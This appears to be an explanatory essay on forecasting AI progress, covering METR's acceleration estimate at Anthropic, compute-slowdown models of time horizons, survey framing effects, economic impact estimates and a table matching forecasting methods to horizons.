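The forecasts changed much more in response to METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

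They responded by extending several simple trends and by keeping only those simulations of the full model that matched the new figure.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste, extended at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
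| Full model, keeping runs with a 1.7-fold effect in November | February 2027 |

Keeping only runs that also showed a 1.2-fold effect in May excluded many of the fastest-accelerating ones, which gave a later date than February. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028.

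The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since several rely on data from one company. The filtered result also depends on simulations to which the model had assigned a very low probability. Those simulations might match METR's figure because their assumptions are right, or because several wrong assumptions happen to produce it. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had not predicted the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion.

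In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) questions how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR found that faster growth in training compute explained little of it, but didn't rule out faster growth in experimental compute as a cause. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. Under one model of AI research, if Anthropic's experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, this alone would have made progress 1.24 times as fast.

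Tadepalli also doubts the reported uplift. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated it to be as high as 12x. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's staff they would give up to keep current models rather than go back to GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40%. He calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3x. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, so this understates how much AI helps compared with having none.

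Tadepalli's other objection would still apply even if METR is right about Anthropic. An AI that automates AI research might still lack the data to become good at law, management or laboratory work. In the project's model, general expertise is a further stage of the same process, and METR's assessment contains no evidence about that step.

### If computing power grows more slowly

The question of what caused the acceleration matters for the future because computing budgets can't keep growing at the present rate forever. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's trend. They use the same research equation as the AI Futures Project, but assume that the only input to research is computing for experiments, X:

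dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

where λ measures how much extra experiments help. The percentage growth of A is then proportional to X^λ/A^β. It settles at a constant rate only when the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, which happens when

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of X

Suppose that the time horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to a power γ, and that training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g. The horizon then grows at a rate of

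γ(1 + λ/β) × g

Everything in front of g is constant, so if growth in computing halves, growth in the time horizon halves too.

A chart of time horizons against dates would not reveal this in advance. Computing grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, so the trend looked as if it depended on time alone. For the same reason, Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart when production grows steadily.

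Slower growth in computing delays distant milestones more than near ones. Suppose a horizon of 40 hours doubles every seven months, and then computing growth halves, so that each doubling takes 14 months. Reaching a work month of 160 hours takes two doublings, so it would take 28 months instead of 14. Reaching a work year of 2,000 hours would take about six and a half years instead of a little over three.

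Whitfill and colleagues applied their formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which computing growth slows around 2028. This moved the forecast for a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability from 2029, on the simple trend, to 2033. At 80% reliability, the forecast was seven years later than on the simple trend. Time horizons have grown faster since then. If they keep doubling every 3.6 months from about 40 hours, they will pass a work month in 2027, before the projected slowdown, which will then affect only longer tasks.

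The evidence for the formula is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the training method was nearly the same throughout. Horizons rose roughly as a power law in the amount of computing, but levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They call this result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

Their main assumption is that computing, not labour, limits research. That rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI keeps improving itself ever faster without more hardware. The forecast therefore also depends on what caused Anthropic's acceleration. If extra experimental compute caused much of it, as Tadepalli suspects, a slowdown in computing would slow progress sharply. If AI researchers caused most of it, they could make up for some of the missing hardware.

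### Choosing what to forecast

Knowing the technology helps little if two forecasters are predicting different things. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers. In some questions they asked when machines would outperform people at every task, and in others they asked when all occupations would be fully automatable.

| Survey | Median date, every task | Median date, all occupations |
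|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the 2023 survey as the latest large one as of early 2026. They explain the 69-year gap by saying that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology. But the question was when occupations would become *automatable*, which depends on what machines could do. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. The researchers surveyed may have pictured actual workplaces when they read "occupation", or thought of narrower tasks when they answered the other question.

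Sarma and colleagues report that framing the question differently can move the median by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. Forecasters would do better to ask about something an observer could check, such as when a model will complete half of a fixed set of month-long programming projects.

Even a correct forecast of capability is not a forecast of AI's effects. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, AI could affect 20% of tasks by wages, automation would pay for itself in 23% of those, and costs there would fall by 15%. A 15% fall in cost raises output per dollar by 17.6%, so the total gain is

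0.20 × 0.23 × 17.6% ≈ 0.8%

Erdil objects that the 20% describes language models of the time, not what AI will be able to do in ten years. He is right that the share should grow, but tripling it would still bring the result to only 2.4% if the other figures stayed the same. The result depends as much on costs and business decisions as on capability.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to improve quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects. On that view, the time horizon could reach a work year on schedule while most offices changed much more slowly. A forecaster of jobs or economic growth would then need evidence about adoption, which capability trends don't provide.

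### Which method suits which forecast

In forecasts a year or two ahead, technical knowledge has a mixed record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress. AI experts did better than "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, but both groups underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, though optimists will look good in any period when progress speeds up. Todd's own "continuation of trend" figures were also too low, so extrapolation had no clear advantage over expertise.

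Scoring a detailed scenario gives a similarly mixed result. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in their own scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. Their detailed account of how AI would improve therefore predicted progress that was too fast, while most forecasts in Todd's comparison were too slow.

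The balance shifts with the length of the forecast and with how much forecasters know about limits.

| Situation | Best starting point | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One or two years ahead, on a task AI partly does | The recent capability trend | Predicted slowdowns have often come late or not at all |
| Three to ten years ahead, on the same task | The trend against computing and research effort | Budgets and automated research can both change its slope |
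| A task on which AI scores close to zero | The data, feedback and computing the task needs | No trend exists, though the order in which tasks fall may be predictable |
| A measured limit is near and no successor works yet | Engineering knowledge | The trend can't show the obstacle |
| Experts suspect a limit, but nobody has measured it | The trend, with some chance of a stall | Early estimates of ceilings tend to be too low |
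| Effects on jobs or output | Records of costs and adoption | High capability doesn't guarantee use |

A suspected limit should outweigh the trend mostly when someone can put a number on it. Chip engineers could calculate how hot future processors would get, so they knew roughly when something had to change. For aircraft, it helped to know who would pay for more speed. LeCun argues that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, but he doesn't give a score at which they will stop improving or a date. Fisher and Severini caution more generally that even detailed knowledge of current AI can't settle what AGI will be like, because AGI doesn't exist yet. Forecasters can, however, track a company's computing budget and revise a ten-year forecast as soon as the budget's growth slows, before capability scores slow too.
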